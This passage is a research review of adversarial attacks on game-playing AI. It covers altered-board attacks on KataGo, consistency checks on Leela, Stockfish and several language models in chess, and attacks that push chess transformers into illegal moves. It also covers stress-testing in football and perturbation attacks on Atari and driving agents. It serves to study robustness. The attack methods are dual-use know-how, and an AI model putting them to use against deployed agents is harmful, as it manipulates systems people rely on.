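The other example is a policy attack on a program using 100 simulations. White should save a group of stones, and the program does so on the original board. After the attacker adds two stones, the program plays elsewhere and the group dies. The players found it hard to verify this outcome, even when they were shown the saving move.

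Lan and colleagues explain that a program that uses search tends to avoid clearly wrong moves, so its remaining errors are subtler. If the opponent can punish a move at once, even a short search will probably find the reply. The search can miss the flaw in a move that fails only after a long sequence, and an amateur has trouble following that sequence too.

This weakens the main result for search. With 50 simulations, the two-stone policy attack succeeded in 13 of 19 games. If people could confirm 70% of those mistakes, about nine games would remain, or just under half. This estimate is rough because the human study mixed different amounts of search. The attack also stops at its first success, so a game with a subtle mistake may contain a clearer one that nobody looked for. The unconfirmed 30% may be real mistakes too, but the only evidence for them comes from the examiner.

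### Could the examiner be wrong?

The examiner is a version of KataGo, and the targets learned by similar self-play, so the examiner and the targets may have the same blind spots. In the games Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of a game it went on to lose. Its estimate often collapsed just one move before the decisive capture. An experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about those games, says that all current neural-network programs badly misjudge the same final positions.

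However, a shared error usually hides a successful attack instead of creating a false success. If the examiner and the target misjudge a board in the same way, their estimates agree and the attack finds nothing. A false success requires the examiner to be wrong where the target is right. Suppose an added stone threatens a group, and the target correctly defends the group. If the examiner misses the threat, it will rate the stone as meaningless and may rate the defence as a blunder. The examiner's hint wouldn't prevent this, because it can only raise the estimate for the altered board.

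Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, measured how often KataGo is wrong by comparing it with an exact solver, a program that can prove the best move in certain endgames. They used 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move 73.6% of the time with 100 simulations and 58.2% of the time without search. KataGo also played matches against the solver, starting from winning positions that were generally easier, and won 90.8% of them with 500 simulations.

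More search didn't always help. In one problem, only K1 wins, but after 25,600 simulations KataGo was spending almost all its visits on F11, which loses. It also put White's chance of winning below 40% after every move, although White was winning. In another problem, it chose a winning move after 1,600 simulations and then switched to a losing one as the search continued.

An examiner with 800 simulations can therefore be wrong about an endgame, and the attack starts its search at the end of the game. This matters most in close games. When the margin is half a point, a one-point mistake can turn a certain win into a certain loss, so a small misjudgement by the examiner can look like a huge blunder by the target. Lan and colleagues discard positions where search changes the examiner's estimate by more than 0.1, but this doesn't help if the estimate is wrong both before and after the search.

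But those endgame problems are much harder than deciding whether to save a large group. The amateurs also agreed with the examiner on every losing move in the sample made by a bare network, which would be unlikely if false successes were common.

Wang and colleagues provide further evidence that doesn't depend on an examiner. They made pairs of boards by swapping the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones to complete or break a ring-shaped group. In two of these pairs, by their analysis, the swap changed the score by at most one point and didn't change which groups would live or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently. These pairs show that a tiny, harmless change can cause a large error, although they involve one known weakness and replace stones instead of adding them.

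### Does the tolerance hide a real change?

Under the examiner's test, a stone is meaningless if it changes the chance of winning by no more than 0.1. A change that small can still matter, as the capture at J3 shows. A stone that lowers Black's chance from 80% to 71% counts as meaningless under this test, but it makes Black's position worse, and a good program's evaluation should reflect that.

But the stone's effect wouldn't justify the errors that count as successes. A value attack compares the target's estimate with the examiner's estimate for the altered board, which already includes any effect of the stone. In this example, the stone lowers the examiner's estimate from 80% to 71%, so the target would have to estimate 21% or less to be wrong by 50 points.

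The policy attack has an extra safeguard, since the new move must already have been a blunder before the stones appeared.

The tolerance therefore affects how well "meaningless" describes the stones more than whether the mistake is real.

### Did the players have too much help?

The amateurs saw the program's original move beside its new one, so they only had to compare two moves.

Lan and colleagues showed the amateurs the program's original move because the programs play far better than the amateurs do. If an amateur failed to see a mistake without that help, the researchers would learn little about whether it was real. The comparison is also fair to the program, because it had chosen the better move itself before the stones were added.

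The help limits what the study can prove. Lan and colleagues say that at least 58% of the games they selected contain positions where "normal humans can be better" than the best programs. Nobody tested this, because no amateur had to choose a move on an altered board without help.

The players may also have expected to find mistakes. Lan and colleagues don't mention any control examples, such as boards where the added stone mattered or where the program's new move was just as good. But the players didn't confirm 30% of the moves by programs with search, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. Their eventual agreement on the last 10% of the stones is weaker evidence, because a group that expects a stone to be harmless may persuade itself that it is.

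A stricter study would show amateurs the two moves in random order, without revealing which was the program's new choice, and include control examples. A second group of amateurs could choose their own moves on the altered boards. Comparing the groups would show whether amateurs also avoid the mistakes they can recognise.

### Does it matter that no sensible players would reach these positions?

The altered positions are legal, but players reach them only by wasting turns.

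Lan and colleagues ask whether programs learn basic knowledge that applies in any legal position. A person who knows that killing a large group matters more than saving four stones doesn't forget it after a pointless move. If a program's skill disappears after one such move, the program has learned something narrower than the person has.

Chess researchers use unfamiliar positions for a similar purpose. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) places pieces at random so that a language model has to calculate and can't rely on remembered patterns. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a chess network on unfamiliar boards and variants of the game, partly to see whether it still follows the rules. Random chess positions are much further from normal play than a Go board with one or two extra stones.

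Self-play trains a program to win games that nearly all start from an empty board, so the program rarely practises on positions altered by added moves. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, describes what such a network learns as "heuristics on top of heuristics". These heuristics work almost all the time, but training doesn't correct them in every rare case.

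The move record raises a separate problem. KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, a guide to studying positions with the program, tells users not to invent an order of moves for a board that has no history. The attack comes close to this by adding two invented moves to a real history. However, a real game with two wasted moves would produce exactly the same input, and users are supposed to enter real games as played.

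KataGo doesn't train only on games from an empty board, either. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector, the program's developer, asks players to send in opening sequences that KataGo misjudges so that some training games can start from them. According to Jane Street, when preparing KataGo for a famous problem, the developer also included failed human solutions for the program to analyse. That training deliberately included positions that the best play would never reach.

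Some simple mistakes also occur in ordinary positions. The ladder is one of the first tactics beginners learn. One player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one useful move at a time. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs often misjudge whether the group will escape, sometimes even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo's developer solved this by giving the network the output of a separate ladder-reading program.

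Because the positions are unnatural, the success rates are a poor guide to how often KataGo would blunder in a match, but the blunders are still real. How much the weakness matters in competition depends on whether an opponent can exploit it through legal play, as some trained opponents have done with other weaknesses.

### A position that needs no examiner

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black is certain to win by following a simple rule. Several columns of black stones stand close together but are not yet connected, and a large white group lies to their right. Black moves first and can do the following on every turn:

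1. If White has just played between two unconnected black groups, connect those two groups.
2. Otherwise, connect any two black groups that are still separate.

White needs two moves to separate a pair of black groups, because there are two empty spaces between them, and Black can always reply after the first. Once all the black groups are connected, they surround the large white group, and Black can capture it and win.

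KataGo, playing both sides, lost this position as Black 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't state how much search it used. They suggest the position is difficult because Black has to follow the rule for a long time without a single error. If Black had to answer ten threats and got each one right 95% of the time, it would survive all ten in about 60% of games.

A person doesn't need to look that far ahead to judge a race in which two groups try to capture each other, according to a commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. If one group has 23 liberties and the other 22, a human applies the rule that the group with more liberties wins, without imagining dozens of moves. The commenter suspects that Go programs may not have learned such rules, only approximations that work well enough for most games.

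The position avoids several objections to Lan and colleagues' method. Anyone can check that the rule works, so no program has to estimate who is winning. Nobody has to choose a tolerance or judge whether a move was bad, either. Since Black can always win, every game that Black loses contains at least one mistake by Black.

It is only one position, and it looks less like a normal game than Lan and colleagues' altered boards do. Wang and colleagues say it is trivial for a person, but they don't report testing anyone on it. It also has no unaltered version that KataGo plays correctly, so it can't show that adding a harmless stone causes a mistake. But it does prove that a program far stronger than any human can lose a position that a player could win by following a short written rule.

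## Do altered positions fool programs for other games?

Researchers have found failures comparable to KataGo's in NoGo, chess and simulated football, although each game needed its own definition of a fair test. These results suggest that such failures aren't peculiar to Go, where a stone in settled territory can have almost no effect.

### NoGo, with a program as verifier

Lan and colleagues also applied their method to 9 by 9 NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal and the first player without a legal move loses. They dropped the rule that added stones must lie in settled territory, but each stone still had to be meaningless. Fewer stones may qualify in NoGo, because each player needs spare moves to outlast the other and a wasted stone can use up one of those moves. The standard rules also forbid passing, so an altered position that includes a pass couldn't arise in a real game,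 although one with an extra stone of each colour could.

NoGo has no human experts, so a program replaced the amateurs as verifier. It used traditional tree search with 1,000 simulations per move and no policy-value network. The target was the network of an AlphaZero-style program playing without search, and the examiner was the same program with 800 simulations. The target had won all 1,000 of its games against the verifier, so it seemed unlikely to make a serious mistake that the verifier could detect.

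In 10 of the program's 20 self-play games, the policy attack at a threshold of 0.5 found a blunder that the verifier recognised. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 30% to 70%. There were about 10,000 possible altered positions per game on average, a sixtieth of the number in Go.

The search was 307 times faster than brute force, compared with at most 232 times in the Go experiments. If Lan and colleagues calculated both figures the same way, the examiner had to check only about one in 500 of the positions that the target evaluated.

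A program can check every example, whereas the amateurs saw only a sample. This verifier also didn't use the target's network, so it was less likely to make the same mistakes. The examiner did use that network and still identified the blunders, which suggests that enough search corrects them, at least when the search starts with a hint.

### Chess positions that must have equal value

In chess, some pairs of positions must have the same value under the rules. If a program gives the two positions in such a pair different values, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, so the test doesn't need an examiner to determine which value is correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, two programs that play far better than any human.

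They used four checks:

- Forced moves: when a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result.
- Recommended moves: playing the program's own choice of best move should hardly change its evaluation.
- Mirroring: if White and Black exchange their entire set-ups, the problem is the same with the colours reversed.
- Rotation and reflection: without pawns or castling, a chessboard has no direction, so turning or flipping it changes nothing.

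A forced move resembles a meaningless stone in Go, since adding either one shouldn't affect who wins. For a forced move, this follows from the rules because the player had no alternative, whereas for a stone it depends on the examiner's estimate and a tolerance of 0.1. Forced moves are also part of normal play, so the objection that the altered Go positions contain wasted turns doesn't apply to them.

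The recommended-move check is less strict than the other three. A program's estimate can legitimately change a little as the game nears its end, so Fluri and colleagues don't count these small changes as failures.

### How often Leela contradicted itself

Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 400 simulations per position. For three of the checks, they took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, with the same four pieces on each side. They compared each of these boards with its rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference.

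Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often its two evaluations differed by more than 0.1 and by more than 0.5.

| Check | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but rotating or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of the chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended the rook move Re8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

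The Go experiments measured winning chances from 0 to 1, so their lowest threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 1.0 on Leela's scale. Fewer than 0.01% of the chess samples differed by that much in any check. This doesn't show that Leela is more robust than KataGo, because Lan and colleagues searched each game for its worst cases and counted games, while the chess figures are shares of positions that nobody had selected for difficulty.

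The way Leela searches probably explains why recommended moves caused more failures than forced ones. Before Re8, Leela divided its 400 simulations among all of Black's moves. After Re8, it could use all 400 on White's replies, so it was more likely to find the checkmate. When a move is forced, every simulation already passes through it, so the searches before and after it are nearly the same.

Even then the two evaluations can differ, because the search's value for a forced move averages the results of all the replies it tried, while the evaluation after the move uses only the best reply. Some of the forced-move failures may therefore come from how Leela combines its search results.

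### Searching for worse contradictions

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeated selection and random change. It worked as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Score each one by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board turns by 180 degrees.
3. Select high-scoring positions and swap pieces between pairs of them.
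4. Change each new position slightly, for example by moving one piece.
5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new positions.

They compared the genetic algorithm with random sampling, using 50,000 positions for each and 1,600 simulations per position. It found up to nine times as many failures. The share of positions with a difference above 0.5 was 0.05% with random sampling and between 0.2% and 0.5% in three runs of the genetic algorithm.

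The advantage appeared only for large differences. Both methods found differences above 0.1 in just under 4% of positions, and random sampling found more differences above 0.05. The failures may also be less varied than the count suggests, because later positions are derived from earlier ones and many may share the same flaw.

### Does more search remove the contradictions?

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of simulations:

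| Simulations | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 simulations, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The decline was almost a straight line on a log-log graph. If that trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search, depending on the threshold.

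The most extreme failures disappeared from the sample with 1,600 or more simulations, when none of the 400,000 positions showed a difference above 0.75. But in the separate test of rotated boards, one run of the genetic algorithm found a difference above 1.0 with 1,600 simulations, so a directed search could find failures that the ordinary sample had missed.

Stockfish 15.1, which uses a different kind of search, also failed all four checks. When it used its neural network and searched enough to match Leela's strength, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.8% to 1.8% of samples. These rates aren't directly comparable with Leela's because Stockfish reports a certain win once its advantage is large enough, while Leela does so only when it finds a forced checkmate. This makes the differences between Stockfish's evaluations look larger.

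Fluri and colleagues also found these contradictions in Stockfish when it used an older evaluation function written by human experts, so they don't require a neural network. When this version searched 81,000 positions per evaluation, 6.9% of the rotated and reflected boards produced a difference above 0.5. When it searched about 4.1 million positions, 0.4% did.

Later work on Stockfish suggests that searching deeply enough can remove such contradictions. *Beyond Accuracy* describes how Martin and colleagues repeated earlier consistency tests that had limited Stockfish to looking 10 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. They reproduced the failures at that depth, but Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth.

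These results apply only to the versions tested, and newer ones may do better. But Stockfish 16.1 was still somewhat inconsistent at a depth of 10. *Beyond Accuracy* used that version as its reference and had to discard pairs of equivalent positions that the engine evaluated too differently.

### Language models on transformed boards

*Beyond Accuracy* applies similar checks to six language models from 2025. Each model received a position in FEN, the standard one-line text notation for chess positions, and estimated White's lead in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The researchers tested 500 pairs for each transformation and called a pair consistent if the two estimates differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop or knight.

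All six models failed when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models often seemed to misread the board. They declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of those refusals they called the position illegal or impossible, and 818 times they said one side had more than one king, although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour.

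The other transformations were easier. The first column below combines three of them: swapping the colours, reflecting the board from left to right, and replacing the FEN text with a description in ordinary English. It shows how often the two estimates differed by more than 300 centipawns, excluding pairs in which an answer was missing or claimed a forced checkmate. The last column shows how many of 500 illegal positions each model correctly refused to evaluate.

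| Model | Inconsistent pairs | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 16.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.6% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.9% | 55.6% |

The FEN text lists the board row by row, normally starting from Black's side. Rotating the board by 180 degrees reverses both the order of the rows and the order of the squares within each row, while the left-to-right reflection keeps the rows in place. The researchers suggest that the models had learned patterns in the usual form of the text and couldn't apply them to the rotated version. Leela avoids this problem because it receives the board as a grid.

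The rotated positions were also strange, because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position still allowed castling but the rotated one didn't, so the researchers used Stockfish to confirm that the two were nearly equal.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, so the results give little evidence of how well the other five models could do if they reasoned first. Each model also evaluated each input only once, so some of the smaller differences may be random variation.

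### Forcing a chess model to play an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether models trained only on lists of chess moves track where the pieces are. Given the moves so far, such a model predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. It never sees a board, so to stay within the rules it has to work out where the pieces are from the moves.

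Each game begins with a ten-move opening from the model's training data. The attacker then plays White against the model, making only legal moves. The attack succeeds when the model answers with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. Every position arises through legal play, without adding stones or rearranging pieces.

The strongest attack looks one reply ahead. Let *s* be the moves so far and *M(b | s, a)* the probability that the model gives to reply *b* after White plays *a*. For every legal move *a*, the attacker finds the most probable illegal reply:

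$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{b \text{ illegal after } a} M(b \mid s, a)$$

The attacker then plays the move with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White has three legal moves, and that the model's most probable illegal reply to each has a probability of 2%, 15% and 40% respectively. The attacker plays the third move. If the model gives some legal reply a probability of 45%, it plays that reply and the game continues. If no legal reply reaches 40%, the model plays the illegal move and the attack succeeds.

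An illegal move is a different kind of failure from KataGo's blunders, because KataGo chooses only among legal moves and errs by picking one that loses. The rules alone are enough to identify an illegal move, but identifying a losing move requires judging how the rest of the game would go. An illegal move suggests that the model has lost track of the pieces or hasn't learned a rule. It doesn't show whether the model can tell good moves from bad ones, and a model that always played legally could still play very badly.

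### How the attack compares with random moves

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, using six sets of games and four training methods. The table shows the six models trained only to predict the next token. A token is a square or, when a pawn promotes, the new piece. In these tests, the models chose each token at random from the four most probable, favoring the more probable ones. The columns compare three ways of choosing White's moves: at random, by playing the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability, and by the attack.

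| Training games | Random moves | Model's preferred moves | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96.3% | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random games | 88.6% | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random games | 70.3% | 31.5% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 95.4% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 8 million games with Stockfish as White | 32.6% | 26.3% | 78.7% |
| 16 million human games from Lichess | 24.6% | 62.3% | 65.4% |

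Training on more games helped in both groups, but every model was still vulnerable. Models trained on small sets of games broke the rules so often that random moves were almost as effective as the attack. The attack made the biggest difference against the model trained on Stockfish's games, more than doubling its failure rate.

When the models always chose their most probable token, most success rates were lower, but the pattern was similar. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, random moves succeeded 67% of the time and the attack 97%. Against the Lichess model, the rates were 11% and about 39%.

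The Lichess model predicted a legal move 99.85% of the time on ordinary games it hadn't seen before. If its errors were independent, only about 5% of games with 35 replies would contain any. But a model with a high average can still have weaknesses that an opponent can look for. KataGo's network similarly handles nearly all altered positions correctly but fails on at least one in most games.

Some failures are less serious than an illegal move. About half of the attack's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games came from the model declaring the game over too early. The same error helps explain why the Lichess model failed so often against its own preferred moves. About 70% of its training games had ended early, usually because a player resigned. When it always chose its most probable token, it wrongly ended 21% of games against those moves and played an illegal move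 in only 3%.

### Familiar openings made the models look safer

The attack on the Lichess model succeeded least often when the game began with an opening from the model's training data. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with openings of random legal moves that weren't in the training set, again having the model choose its most probable token. The attack's success rate rose from about 39% with the training-data openings to 67% after 10 random moves by each player, 79% after 20 and 86% after 30.

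They suggest that training on good games leads the model to steer play back towards familiar positions, which hides gaps in its knowledge of the rules. A similar explanation for KataGo's failures is that self-play rarely produces positions with wasted moves. The chess experiment tests the effect of unfamiliarity more directly, because the same model faced the same attack and only the openings changed.

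Balogh and Jelasity also trained some models to predict every legal move instead of only the move played. This should teach the rules more directly, since a record of good games doesn't show whether an absent move is illegal or just bad. These models lasted longer. When the training data was 10 million random games, the attack took an average of 81 moves to end a game, compared with 52 for ordinary training. But it still succeeded in 99% of games, partly because many models trained this way broke down after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data.

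The models' internal activity contained more information about the board than their moves suggested. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the position of each piece from that activity. They then tried an attack designed to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. This attack was much weaker than the main one. When it did cause an illegal move in the model trained on 10 million random games, the move was legal on the probe's version of the board only 14% of the time. So the information needed to reject the move was usually available, but the model didn't use it properly in its prediction.

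The main models were small, with 86 million parameters, and used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Models with the newer LLaMA design did no better. The model trained on Lichess games failed in 23% of games against random moves and 66% of games against the attack when it always chose the most probable token.

### Difficult situations in football

In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) tests TiZero, a program that learned to control a team in the simulator Google Research Football. Because football has no list of legal moves to search, and a small change in a player's position can matter, Samvelyan looks for situations where TiZero plays much worse than another team would.

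The search, called MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell, it stores the worst situation found so far for TiZero, with a separate entry for each of several reference policies, which are other ways of controlling the team. It then repeats four steps:

1. Select a stored situation and change it at random.
2. Estimate how well TiZero and the reference policy each do from there.
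3. Subtract TiZero's result from the reference policy's. The difference is called regret.
4. Store the new situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell.

Regret serves the same purpose as the lost winning chance in the Go policy attack. If a team will concede a goal whatever it does, TiZero and the reference policy both do badly and the regret is low. The search therefore favours situations that TiZero could have handled better, just as the Go attack skips positions that are already lost. A reference policy needn't be stronger than TiZero overall, because doing better from one situation is enough to show that TiZero had a better option there.

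Keeping a separate entry for each cell also makes the search return varied weaknesses. The Go attack stops at its first success in a game, and the genetic algorithm for chess can fill its population with similar positions, but MADRID keeps searching all 160 parts of the pitch. Samvelyan ran it with three random seeds, and some of the failures it found involved the offside rule.

These situations don't meet the definition of adversarial states used for Go, because MADRID doesn't start from a situation that TiZero handles correctly or require the change to be harmless. It can therefore reveal poor play without showing that an irrelevant detail caused it. It can also miss a weakness that TiZero shares with every reference policy, because regret stays low when none of them does better.

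## How do attacks spread over several moments of a game work?

A sequential attack changes what the agent sees, usually the pixels on a screen, but not the game itself. The agent then chooses a bad action in the real game. Each action affects what happens next, so the harm can build up over several moments.

Most of the targets are agents trained on old Atari video games. An agent typically receives the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and its neural network turns them into an action without looking ahead. Two common types are DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and A3C, which gives each action a probability.

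### The attack budget

An attacker who could repaint every screen could make any agent fail, so researchers set a budget that limits the size of each change and sometimes the number of moments at which the attacker may make one. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{where the agent sees } s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

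Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the true screen at moment *t* and *δ<sub>t</sub>* is the change to it. The switch *b<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the attacker acts at that moment and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the largest number of moments at which the attacker can act. Lin and colleagues also kept the change to every pixel below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same size as in the panda attack.

Finding the best attack exactly is infeasible because a game of 100 moments has 2<sup>100</sup> possible choices of when to attack, and every change alters the screens that follow. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which differ mainly in how they choose the moments.

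### Attacking only at decisive moments

OpenAI's early attack changed every screen. Lin and colleagues argued that this wastes effort and makes the attack easier to detect. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, a wrong movement does no harm while the ball is far from the agent's paddle but loses the point just before the ball arrives.

Their timed attack finds such moments from the agent's own preferences:

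$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t, a) - \min_a \pi(s_t, a)$$

The function *π(s, a)* is the probability the agent gives to action *a*. If it gives "up" 95% and "down" 1%, then *c* is 0.94, which suggests the choice matters. If all actions are equally likely, *c* is 0. The attacker acts only when *c* reaches a chosen threshold and then looks for a small change to the screen that makes the agent take its least preferred action. For DQN, the attacker first converts the estimated values into probabilities.

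On average across five Atari games, the timed attack did as much damage as attacking every screen, but it changed only 25% of the screens. DQN agents were easier to attack than A3C agents in most of the games, though not in Pong.

### Luring an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second method, which they call the enchanting attack, tries to bring the agent to a particular state. The attacker needs a model that predicts future screens from the current one and a list of actions, and then works as follows:

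1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions and predict where each one leads.
2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
3. Take the best sequence and change the current screen so that the agent chooses its first action.
4. Let the game move on by one moment, then plan again from the new state.

Planning again at every moment matters because the agent may not take the intended action.

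To test the method without choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues let the agent play for a while and saved the game. They then took random actions for a set number of moments and used the resulting screen as the target. Next, they restored the saved game, ran the attack, and counted it as a success if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the target. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time with targets up to about 40 moments away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and the model predicted future screens less accurately.

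This measures control over the agent rather than harm to it, since a random target may not be bad for the agent. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the agent would have ended up equally close without an attack, which could be fairly often for targets only a few moments away.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a goal that lasts the whole game. They attached a second network to a trained Pong agent to change every input the agent received. They trained this network to earn a point whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's edge, while the agent's own network stayed fixed. The eight agents they attacked scored about as well on the new goal as agents trained for it from the start.

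The attack limited the total size of its changes. Spread evenly over the four screens, the usual limit would shift each pixel by about 1.7% of the brightness range, which Tretschk and colleagues say is visible but wouldn't disturb a human player. Even a tenth of that limit raised the score on the attacker's goal. Limits larger than the usual one gave less consistent results, perhaps because the attacking network didn't train reliably.

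They also tried using a separate network to choose each action and a gradient attack to induce it. This worked about as well on the five agents they had trained themselves, which took the intended action 86% to 95% of the time. It did much worse on three agents trained by OpenAI, which did so only 49% to 61% of the time. This gap grows over a long plan. If each attempt works independently 90% of the time, ten in a row succeed 35% of the time, but if each works 55% of the time, ten in a row succeed only about once in 400 tries.

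### Predicting the damage before attacking

The best moment to attack isn't always when the agent has a strong preference. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that in the driving game TORCS, the timed attack tended to act on straight roads. The agent has strong preferences there because it earns the most reward, but it can easily recover from a mistake. A mistake near a corner is much more likely to cause a crash.

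Their critical point attack predicts the consequences instead. At each moment, the attacker does the following:

1. Predict the state *M* moments ahead if nobody interferes.
2. List the sequences of *N* actions that the attacker could induce, starting now.
3. For each sequence, predict the state *M* moments ahead, with the agent acting normally after the first *N*.
4. Measure how much more dangerous that state is than the one in step 1.
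5. If the difference exceeds a threshold, carry out the sequence. Otherwise, wait one moment and start again.

The attacker has to define danger separately for each game. In TORCS, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the road. They set *N* to 1 and *M* to 3 because a bad turn of the wheel takes a few moments to show its effect. They tried 200 steering angles at each moment. Their predictions of whether an attack would cause a crash were correct 81.5% of the time.

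The number of sequences grows quickly with *N*. An agent with six possible actions has 36 sequences of two, while an agent choosing among 200 steering angles has 40,000. In the description, the attacker picks the most damaging sequence, but the published algorithm stops at the first one above the threshold. In both versions, the attacker may act at a fairly good moment and miss a better one later.

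Sun and colleagues also trained an attacking agent that needs no definition of danger. At each moment, it decides whether to attack and which action to induce, and its reward is the negative of the target's. The table shows how many moments each method needed for a comparable effect.

| Game | Timed attack | Critical point attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
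| TORCS | 80 | 1 | Not reported |

On four simulated robot tasks, the learned attack needed between one and five moments.

Sun and colleagues contrast their results with the 25% of moments that the timed attack needed, but that figure is Lin and colleagues' average over five Atari games. In the new comparison, the timed attack needed 9% of moments in Pong, 4.5% in Breakout and 20% in TORCS, so the improvement is large in TORCS and smaller in the other two. Six moments are 9% of about 67, so the Pong count probably covers a single point rather than a whole game, which lasts until one side has 21 points.

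### When the worst single mistake is the wrong place to start

An attacker who always does the most immediate damage is called greedy. This strategy can go wrong. Suppose an agent in a game is carrying coins, and the attacker can alter the screen at two successive moments. At the first moment, the attacker can make the agent either drop three coins or pay one coin to step onto a narrow bridge.

| First induced action | Coins lost at once | Worst second action | Coins lost in total |
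|---|---|---|---|
| Drop three coins | 3 | Drop one more | 4 |
| Step onto the bridge | 1 | Step off the side and lose ten | 11 |

If the attacker can make only one change, dropping the coins is worse for the agent, because an agent left alone would cross the bridge safely. With two changes, the attacker should start with the bridge, which a greedy attacker never does. An attacker that compares whole sequences of two changes, as in the critical point attack, finds this better start.

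Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, tried to limit how much a greedy attacker can lose in this way. They studied teams of agents in a simulated chase, where the attacker changes both what agents observe and the actions they take. The attacker relies on a critic, a network that estimates future reward. If its estimates are never wrong by more than *ε<sub>Q</sub>*, and rewards one moment later count *γ* times as much, they state that the gap between the greedy attack and the best possible one is at most

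$$\frac{2\varepsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

This can't be right as it stands, because it implies that the greedy attack is optimal when the critic is perfect (*ε<sub>Q</sub>* = 0). In the coin game, a critic that perfectly predicts normal play still favours dropping the coins. With *γ* = 0.9, the agent loses 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 under the greedy attack and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 under the better one.

The error comes from a term that the proof leaves out "for simplicity". The critic predicts what happens when nobody attacks again, so it misjudges states where a further attack would do great harm. Let *D* be the most damage the greedy attack can do from any state. Restoring the term gives

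$$\frac{2\varepsilon_Q + 2\gamma D}{1-\gamma}$$

In the coin game, *D* is 10 for an agent already on the bridge, and the corrected limit is 180. This limit is valid but far too loose to be useful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal attacker might accept little damage now to lure the agents into a trap.

Their experiments also give only limited support to the greedy attack. At most, it lowered a team's average reward by 9.9%, from 194.7 to 175.4. Random changes to the same observations and actions lowered it to 177.2, and scores varied so much between games that the 1.8-point difference could easily be chance.

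### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

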